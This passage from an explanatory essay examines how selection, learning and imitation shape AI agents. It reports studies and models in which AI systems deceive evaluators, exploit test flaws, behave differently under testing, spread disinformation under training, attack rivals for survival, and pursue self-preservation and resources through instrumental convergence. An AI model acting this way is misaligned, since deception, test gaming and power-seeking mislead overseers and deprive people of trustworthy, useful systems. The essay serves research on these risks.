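Pilgrim and colleagues compare the resulting agents, which were cheap to run but useless to customers, to the selfish AI that Hendrycks describes. The agents fit his broad definition of selfishness because they spread at people's expense. But the experiment could not show whether markets produce aggression, since the agents could not communicate, trade or interfere with one another.

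The harm also depended on customers who paid for wrong answers. When the market penalised mistakes, it produced accurate agents. Many real customers pay by the token and cannot easily check the answers, so the danger is plausible, but results from one model doing arithmetic cannot show how common it is.

### When AIs design their successors

In this market, each new prompt was a variation on an old one. In April 2026 Harris published a mathematical model of a more extreme case, in which an AI may design a successor that has little in common with it. In the model, people still decide how much computing power each AI's successors receive, and this amount is the AI's fitness, but they do not control which successors it proposes.

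The model represents the possible AI designs as an infinite tree. Each AI is a branching point, and each branch leads to a successor that it might design, with some probability. Evolution can only move outwards along the branches, whereas in biology a later mutation can reverse an earlier one.

An AI's long-run success in this model depends on its whole line of descendants. Harris measures this success by the "lineage exponent", the average factor by which the lineage multiplies per generation in the long run. This average is a geometric mean, because growth in successive generations multiplies. Suppose one lineage's fitness alternates between 1 and 4, while another's is always 2.4. The first has the higher arithmetic mean, 2.5, but it grows only fourfold every two generations, while the second grows 5.76-fold. If they start out equal in size, the second makes up 86% of the population after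 ten generations.

Fitness does not necessarily rise in this model. If every AI designs a single kind of successor that is less fit than itself, fitness falls in each generation, and selection cannot prevent this because there are no alternative successors to select from. Fisher's theorem does not apply, since it assumes that offspring inherit their parents' fitness.

Harris proves that average fitness will approach the highest value any reachable design can have if two conditions hold. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every AI must have at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and produces only further copies of itself. For example, suppose an AI with a fitness of 3 produces a locked copy one time in ten and otherwise designs successors that, like all their descendants, have a fitness of 1. The locked copies will eventually make up nearly all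 of the population, so average fitness will approach 3.

| Generation | Locked copies of the original | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.2 |
| 2 | 25% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 75% | 2.5 |
| 5 | 90% | 2.8 |

Without locked copies, average fitness would stay at 1. A developer that keeps an old model and can return to it has a similar safeguard against bad redesigns. But if fitness has no upper limit, large numbers of very unfit AIs can keep appearing despite the locked copies. Even when nearly all AIs end up close to maximum fitness, that may not be safe enough if a single bad one could cause a catastrophe.

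### Whether objective tests would stop deception

High fitness is good for people only if they give computing power to AIs that are useful to them. Harris considers AIs that can gain computing power both by being capable and by deceiving their evaluators. If the two gains add up, and successors inherit capability and deceptiveness independently, evolution maximises both under the locking conditions.

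Suppose every AI has a baseline fitness of 1, capability adds 1 and deception adds 0.5. At the start, 10% of AIs are capable and 10% are deceptive, with deception equally common among capable and less capable AIs. Each AI makes exact copies of itself.

| | Start | After 10 generations | After 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable AIs, if deception pays | 10% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| Deceptive AIs, if deception pays | 10% | 52% | 91% |
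| Capable AIs, if deception does not pay | 10% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Deceptive AIs, if deception does not pay | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective performance, such as a score on a computational task, instead of by human judgment. In this example, that would stop deception from spreading but would not remove existing deceptive AIs. Their share would fall only if deception made them worse at the task or people detected and penalised it.

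Harris acknowledges that an AI might also raise its score by exploiting flaws in the test. If this cheating adds 0.5 to the AI's fitness, it will spread just as deception does in the table. In the work of Cicala and colleagues, the programs that behaved differently during tests evolved under purely automatic scoring.

A further difficulty is that Harris assumes capability and deceptiveness are independent. If the AIs with the highest scores also tend to be deceptive, rewarding the score will make deception more common even when it fools nobody during the test. The price per token in the arithmetic market was objective, yet it led to wrong answers. Objective tests remove one reason for deception to spread, but they are safe only if they also measure the other things people care about.

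The model leaves out communication between AIs and the reuse of code from several earlier systems. Both could affect which traits spread.

### Cooperation across generations of language models

AIs cannot help or harm one another in either the market or Harris's model. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) was an early study in which they could. Twelve agents played a game in which a donor could give up some of its resources and the recipient received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, so donors could not expect the recipient to repay them. But donors could see how much the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, and how generous earlier donors in the chain of encounters leading up to that turn had been.

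After 12 rounds, the richest half of the agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the game began again. Over ten generations, average resources rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell slightly with GPT-4o. With Claude, cooperation developed in only three of five runs. First-generation agents had given away an average of at least 50% of their resources in those three runs, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two.

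In another version, donors could spend some of their resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. This option helped the Claude agents, which used it in 0.06% of encounters, but the Gemini agents used it in 14% and became much poorer as a result.

Selection may not be the main reason for the differences between models. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. In the Price equation, such changes belong to the transmission term. Vallinder and Hughes could not separate these changes from the effects of selection, so Pilgrim and colleagues included a neutral condition.

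Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, tested four newer models: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and turned them into code. Three ways of eliciting the strategies gave 12 combinations of model and method. In simulated populations of 12 players, types with higher payoffs tended to replace the others until only one type was left.

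If all types did equally well, each type's chance of taking over would equal its initial share. The table gives the range of results across the 12 combinations.

| Aggressive players at the start | Aggressive takeovers without errors | Aggressive takeovers when 10% of moves are errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 (33%) | 2% to 27% | 14% to 40% |
| 8 of 12 (67%) | 12% to 65% | 52% to 77% |

Without errors, aggressive players always did worse than chance. Errors helped them, probably by setting off retaliation, as they do between tit-for-tat players.

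However, the label "aggressive" can mislead. One method had a model criticise and rewrite its own strategies. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this more than doubled the payoff when two aggressive strategies met, but it also cut the gap between how often cooperative and aggressive strategies cooperated from 56 percentage points to 16. The aggressive strategies apparently did better largely because the rewriting made them less aggressive.

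In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found much less cooperation in large groups. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies that put either the group or the individual first. In a population of 512 simulated users, users tended to copy the model and attitude chosen by others whose agents earned more.

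In one game, each player could keep 1 unit or contribute it to a fund that doubled the money and split it equally among all players. A contributor got back 0.5 units of its own contribution in a group of four, but about 0.03 in a group of 64. After 2,000 generations, 60% of users chose selfish agents in groups of four and 89% did in groups of 64. On a scale from the worst possible total payoff to the best, the small groups reached 65% and the large ones 4%. Selfish agents also dominated the large groups in two other games, but groups of four reached 91% in one of them, which involved sharing a natural resource.

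Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open why the two studies differ, but the general theory of cooperation suggests two possible reasons. Two players who meet for 1,000 rounds can respond to each other's defections, whereas players in the large groups saw only how many others had cooperated, so they could not single out the defectors. Small groups also vary more from one another by chance, so some consist mostly of cooperators and earn high payoffs. Newer models have not removed this problem, and whether selection favours selfish agents still depends on how the agents interact.

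### Telling selection from learning and imitation

In these populations, the number of agents with each strategy changed over time. The users in the study by Willis and colleagues copied one another, but this still counts as selection because it made some choices more common than others. An agent's behaviour can also change, or be selfish from the start, without any selection among agents. The table gives possible ways to tell these cases apart.

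| Process | What changes | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection among copies | How common each variant is | Choose at random which variants to remove and copy |
| One agent's learning | How the same agent behaves after feedback | Withhold the feedback but keep the agent |
| Imitation of human text | Possibly nothing, since the behaviour may be there from the start | Describe the same situation in different words, or change the training text |

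In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, one Qwen and one Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story, and 20 simulated people chose between them. Training then made the model more likely to write messages like the preferred one. A second method also taught the model to predict the audience's comments.

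With the second method, Qwen's social media posts beat those of the untrained model 57.5% of the time, but the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama won 54.9% of its election contests after the same training, while disinformation in its messages rose from 5.1% to 6.4%. Disinformation rose even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons they emphasise.

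The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more popular while disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in popularity. Audience approval can therefore encourage deception, but popularity and deception do not always rise together. People also preferred Llama's trained sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gains in popularity extended beyond simulated audiences.

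Training selected among messages here, but no model was copied more than another. If customers then chose the trained models over more honest ones, selection among models would spread the behavior that training had produced.

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents bid for contracts, review the results and revise their instructions once. When the agents had permission to deceive, the share of contracts won by one model, Qwen3-Max-Preview, rose from 12% to 56%, and its bids contained more false claims. Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", but they did not test whether a rare honest strategy could spread in a population of deceivers. Their result shows learning, but the deception began earlier. Before any revision, and without permission to deceive, all six models made false claims in at least 84% of single-round sessions.

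*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) compares simple agents, which copy the settings of others with higher payoffs, with language-model agents, which adjust to what they observe and vote on a shared norm.

Some AI agents attack or share resources from the start, before any selection among them. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed pairs of agents with little energy left in a simulated world without food. The agents had no instructions to survive, but they could share energy or kill each other for it. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, while Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared in 83%. When the researchers described the situation as a game, GPT-4o attacked in 17% of trials.

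Masumori and Ikegami attribute this behaviour to patterns that models learn from their training text. The effect of the wording supports this explanation, since a settled drive to survive should not depend so much on whether the prompt mentions a game. The percentages are rough, however. They are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each condition had only six trials.

*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) likewise attributes the cooperation and aggression of its simulated agents to the models' training. When agents had to compete to survive under moderate pressure, 9% to 14% of their actions were attacks. The attacks disappeared when all agents survived and competed only to reproduce.

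*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes a simulation in which some agents, the selfish type, were prompted to care about their own survival and reproduction. The prompt did not require them to attack their own type, but one attacked another selfish agent without provocation, reasoning that its own type was the "most dangerous" competition. Selection would tend to remove a general habit of attacking one's own type, because the victims carry the same trait. The selfish agents weakened one another and were outnumbered when they confronted the moral agents, who worked together.

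## Replicators that can foresee selection

A lethal driving allele can spread until it wipes out the population that carries it, because genes cannot foresee the effects of their spread. People can foresee such effects, and some machines might too. An agent that understood selection could try to keep what it values without losing the competition, or try to end the competition. The pessimistic argument is modeled on genes and omits this possibility. Economists and philosophers have mostly debated the issue through the extreme case of space settlement, where growth could last a very long time and would be hard to control.

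### Colonists selected for speed

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the American economist Robin Hanson modelled a wave of colonisation spreading from star to star. Colonists land at an "oasis", build up resources and launch "seeds" towards other oases. Hanson assumed that colonists' values vary or can change, that each colony acts on its own values, and that an empty oasis goes to whoever arrives first. He thought property rights would be especially hard to enforce against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

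Suppose each colony at the front launches 1,000 seeds and ten survive to start new colonies. A colony could then launch earlier, or build fewer but faster seeds, and still expect at least one successor. Its descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. This continues until any further gain in speed would make the lineage die out. At that point, an average of only one of each colony's seeds survives.

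Hanson's colonists use foresight to choose when to leave, how fast to fly and how much of their resources to use to protect their seeds, taking account of what other colonists will do. They will wait indefinitely for a return on an investment, as long as the return keeps up with the wave. But selection has determined what they use their foresight for. Colonists who would rather stay and build a lasting civilisation drop out of the front, so the front consists of those who put speed first. Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

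The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman had earlier used selection to predict the opposite. They argued that aggressive civilisations would destroy themselves with their own weapons, so only peaceful ones would last long enough to colonise the galaxy. Hanson's assumptions are more explicit, but he acknowledged that he had left out agreements between colonies and slower waves of colonists with different values. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. It also depends on the length of each trip. *Space races* notes that Hanson's colonists travel short distances, so selection acts over many generations, whereas long-range colonisation would involve only a few.

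### Whether competition would remove what people value

"The Future of Human Evolution", a 2004 essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes a similar danger that doesn't depend on space travel. In one of his scenarios, people who have become software hand over more and more of their thinking to standard modules, until nobody conscious is left. In another, minds that only work outcompete those that spend time on humour, love, art and play. This can happen without anyone attacking anyone, because the minds that only work can afford more copies of themselves.

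An individual who sees the problem must still either give up the valued activity or lose ground to those who do. Bostrom's remedy was a "singleton", a single decision-making authority at the highest level that could control the competition. It might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a dominant machine or even a shared moral code that could maintain itself.

The blog post *On Evolved Values* makes the same point with the colour purple. Someone may succeed in spreading purple around the world, but if purple doesn't help its promoters multiply, it will decline along with them.

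*When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that human values are not arbitrary, because they came from the same harsh competition that produced the rest of complex life, and that competition might create friendship and curiosity again. However, a commenter on a LessWrong version of the talk objects that a sufficiently capable AI would not need built-in curiosity or play, since it could work out when exploring or playing was useful, and that it could cooperate without caring about its partners.

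The objection is a good one, because competition can produce a trait and later remove it when circumstances change, as it did with the eyes of cave fish. It is harder to say whether this would happen to consciousness. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025) that any intelligent agent able to model itself might be conscious, in which case competition could not remove consciousness without also removing a useful ability. He is less confident that the same is true of pleasure.

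### Copying without much evolution

Both scenarios need enough selection to change what agents are like. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that competition between things that copy themselves does not guarantee that much selection. He used the Price equation to consider how much there would be.

Corporations compete, go bankrupt and occasionally spin off new companies. But a company owes much of its character to its leaders, who can't be copied into a spin-off. If a company barely resembles its great-great-grandparent, selection from more than four generations ago has left almost no trace. DNA can preserve a gene long enough for it to spread through a population and for another gene to build on it. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread. He concluded that human intelligence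 produces most of the complex features of companies, and that bankruptcy only selects among the results.

Self-copying nanodevices, tiny machines that build others like themselves, could have excellent heredity and still hardly evolve. Yudkowsky considered a proposal to encrypt their instructions so that changing one bit would scramble the whole text, making nearly every copying error fatal. The devices would also run out of material after a few generations. He argued that limited resources are not enough to keep evolution going, because many individuals must also keep dying to make room for new ones. He found this frightening rather than reassuring, since such devices could consume the Earth and then never become anything more interesting.

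A reader replied that a single step of selection can be enough to do great harm. If a million devices have a mechanism that stops them copying, and it is broken in one of them, that device's descendants will outnumber all the others after 20 doublings. Most of the population is now of a different type, although no complex adaptation has evolved. Hanson's colonists also need only this kind of sorting, provided that a few of them prefer speed at the start. We can therefore use Yudkowsky's conditions to predict when elaborate new adaptations will evolve, but fewer of them have to hold for an existing type to take over.

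### How much a small difference in growth matters

In a simple example, two lineages start at equal size and copy themselves perfectly. One grows by 2% per period. The other steadily devotes a little of its resources to something it values, such as art, and grows by 1.9%. The table compares this with two other ways of supporting art.

| How the second lineage pays for art | Its share after 100 periods | After 1,000 | After 5,000 |
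|---|---|---|---|
| It grows by 1.9% instead of 2% in every period | 48% | 27% | 0.7% |
| It gives up one period of growth at the start, then grows by 2% | 49.5% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| It grows by 2% and postpones art until growth ends | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A reduction in growth too small to notice over 100 periods almost eliminates the lineage's share after 5,000, but only if the reduction occurs in every period. Even then, the lineage itself grows, reaching about 150 million times its original size after 1,000 periods.

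Growth is unlikely to last for 5,000 periods. At 2% per period, a lineage that began as one kilogram would by then have more mass than the Milky Way. When growth stops, the shares also stop changing, unless deaths keep making room and the 2% lineage keeps filling it faster than its rivals. How much an agent can achieve through foresight therefore depends on whether it can postpone what it values and keep its share after growth stops.

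### Growing first and spending later

The researcher Carl Shulman applied this reasoning to Hanson's colonists in 2012. He compared "Locusts", who care only about expanding, with "Eudaimonians", who want to fill the universe with happy lives. The Eudaimonians can expand just as ruthlessly and create the happy lives afterwards. Their probes need only a few extra instructions, which might slow them by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light years, they would fall a hundredth of a light year behind the Locusts, far less than the differences that chance would produce.

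Even this penalty would be decisive over an infinite distance, but the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the race must end. Near the end, burning resources for additional speed gains less and less, and the Eudaimonians can stop doing it. Hanson agreed that colonists could win a large share this way if they first competed as aggressively as everyone else, but said that it would take a lot of foresight and self-control.

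In 2013 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued more generally that an agent that plans well and cares about the future will gather resources and defend itself, whatever it ultimately wants. Evolution had to give animals drives that lead them to reproduce, because they do not plan backwards from distant goals. Christiano also noted that machines might pass on their values exactly, which human parents cannot do. Selection would then not favour one patient planner's values over another's. It would still remove agents that cared little about the distant future, so Christiano concluded that selection favours patience. Since he thought people's long-term preferences were more altruistic than their short-term ones, he expected the future to be more altruistic than the present.

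*Should we expect the future to be good* objects that fanatics can be patient too. It uses the replicator equation to model a population in which 1% are altruists who care about the long term, 0.2% are fanatics and the rest care mainly about the near future. If altruists spread at a rate of 1.5, fanatics at 1.8 and everyone else at 1, the altruists rise to just over 20% and then decline as the fanatics take over. The rates are invented, and nobody knows which group would spread faster over centuries, but the example shows that selection for patience need not favour altruism. The essay adds that altruists may hesitate to act for fear of unforeseen harm, while people with no interest in the distant future may still change it greatly.

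### When a rival's strategy is not worth copying

Shulman's reply works only if agents with good values can do whatever their rivals do. Christiano later called this the strategy-stealing assumption. Carlsmith lists several ways it could fail:

- Good agents may refuse to lie or steal, even when it would help them.
- The winning strategy may involve suffering or tyranny, so that using it destroys what they wanted to protect.
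- They may have to defend people, who are fragile, while their rivals have no such weakness.
- They may spend resources on keeping their values stable, which a rival that does not care about its successors' values can save.

Caring about others can also be a disadvantage in a conflict. Suppose two civilisations with equal forces and equal ability to plan claim the same galaxy, and a war would destroy 40% of its value and give each side an even chance of winning the rest. A civilisation that cares only about its own holdings can expect 30% of the galaxy's value from fighting and nothing from giving way, so it fights. Its opponent thinks the galaxy would be two thirds as valuable in the other side's hands as in its own. For this opponent, fighting is worth 50% of the galaxy's value and giving way is worth 67%, so it gives way and the less caring civilisation gets the galaxy.

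Locusts could also have an advantage in the race itself. A Locust would consume a whole galaxy for a small increase in speed, but a Eudaimonian that did so would destroy the resources it hoped to use. This advantage matters less if settlers can defend what they already hold. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed that defenders have the advantage in space with about 80% probability, and so estimated that leaving Locusts alone would lose about 20% of the future's value.

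### Selected behaviour and reasoned behaviour

Christiano's planners compete because they have worked out that competing helps, and they could compete without any history of selection. In 2008 the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, keep their goals unchanged and acquire resources. A machine whose only goal is to win at chess can win more games if it has more computers, and it can't win any if someone switches it off. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of different goals to lead to the same intermediate aims. Carlsmith said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that power is useful for many values almost by definition.

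Instrumental convergence gives a separate reason to expect competitive behaviour from machines. It could apply to a single machine with no ancestors, offspring or rivals of its own kind. It requires the ability to plan and a goal that more resources would serve. A replicator need not have either, and bacteria, for example, copy themselves without planning.

Evidence could help to tell the two sources of competitive behaviour apart.

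| Test | If selection produced the behaviour | If the agent reasoned it out |
|---|---|---|
| Look at agents before any have left more copies than others | The behaviour is no more common than chance or design would make it | It may already be common |
| Make extra resources useless for the agent's goal | It tends to continue, as people's taste for sugar does when food is plentiful | It should stop once the agent understands the change |
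| Compare lineages that succeeded for different reasons | It differs between lineages | It is similar in all capable planners whose goals need resources |
| Prevent the agent from planning ahead | It may continue | It should become rarer |

No single test would settle the matter. A language model that attacks a rival before any selection among agents may be imitating human writing, as Masumori and Ikegami suggested of their simulated agents. Training can also instil a habit that persists when circumstances change. And an agent that reasons well might behave differently if it recognised the test.

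The two sources can also merge. Carlsmith points out that an agent may gain an advantage by valuing power for its own sake instead of as a means. Selection would then favour agents that seek power without considering what it is for. Behaviour that began as a sensible plan could become a fixed drive, so researchers would need to repeat these tests over many generations.

### Stopping selection on purpose

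Domestication lets people choose which variants multiply, but agents with foresight might also prevent their own lineages from evolving by copying themselves very accurately. Suppose a program has a billion symbols, and each has a one in a million chance of being copied wrongly. An average copy then has 1,000 errors. If the program instead makes three independent copies and takes the majority version of each symbol, the average falls to about 0.003, or roughly one error in every 330 finished programs. More copies would reduce it further. Accurate copying can also evolve without foresight, as it did when some of Hintze's populations stopped mutating.

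But accurate copying prevents only new variation. The lineages growing at 2% and 1.9% copied themselves perfectly, and the faster one still took over. If an agent starts with a value that slows its replication, preserving that value exactly also preserves the disadvantage.

Variation can also return in other ways. Yudkowsky mentioned assembly errors outside the encrypted instructions, such as a faulty robot arm that builds more faulty arms, although he doubted that many would speed up copying. Identical programs may diverge as they learn from different experiences. They may also redesign themselves in response to new circumstances, and an agent that forbids all redesign could lose to one that allows it. To keep its values while improving its abilities, an agent would have to know which changes affect only the abilities.

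The other method is an agreement that removes the advantage of growing faster. In the example, taking 0.098% of the faster lineage's holdings in each period would keep the shares equal. Even without such a levy, if one member in a million cheated by growing 2% per period while the others kept to 1.9%, its descendants would need about 14,000 periods to reach half the population. That would give enforcers plenty of time to act, although such a small difference in growth would be hard to detect.

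Carlsmith is optimistic about agreements to end races that everyone would rather avoid. Two civilisations that want resources for later use both lose if they burn them for speed, so both have a reason to agree to stop. A Locust likes burning resources, so it has no such reason. Good agents cannot get it to stop by bargaining, and would have to prevent it from arising or becoming powerful.

Distance makes this harder, because an authority that learns of a violation years late may never catch the violator's ship if it is travelling at nearly the speed of light. Civilisations that limited competition among themselves could also meet others that had not, though Carlsmith suspects that nobody else is within reach. Any authority strong enough to stop dangerous competitors everywhere could suppress harmless ones too. It might become tyrannical, or stop people from learning and experimenting. Selection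 could also continue inside it, if the officials who most wanted power were the ones who rose.
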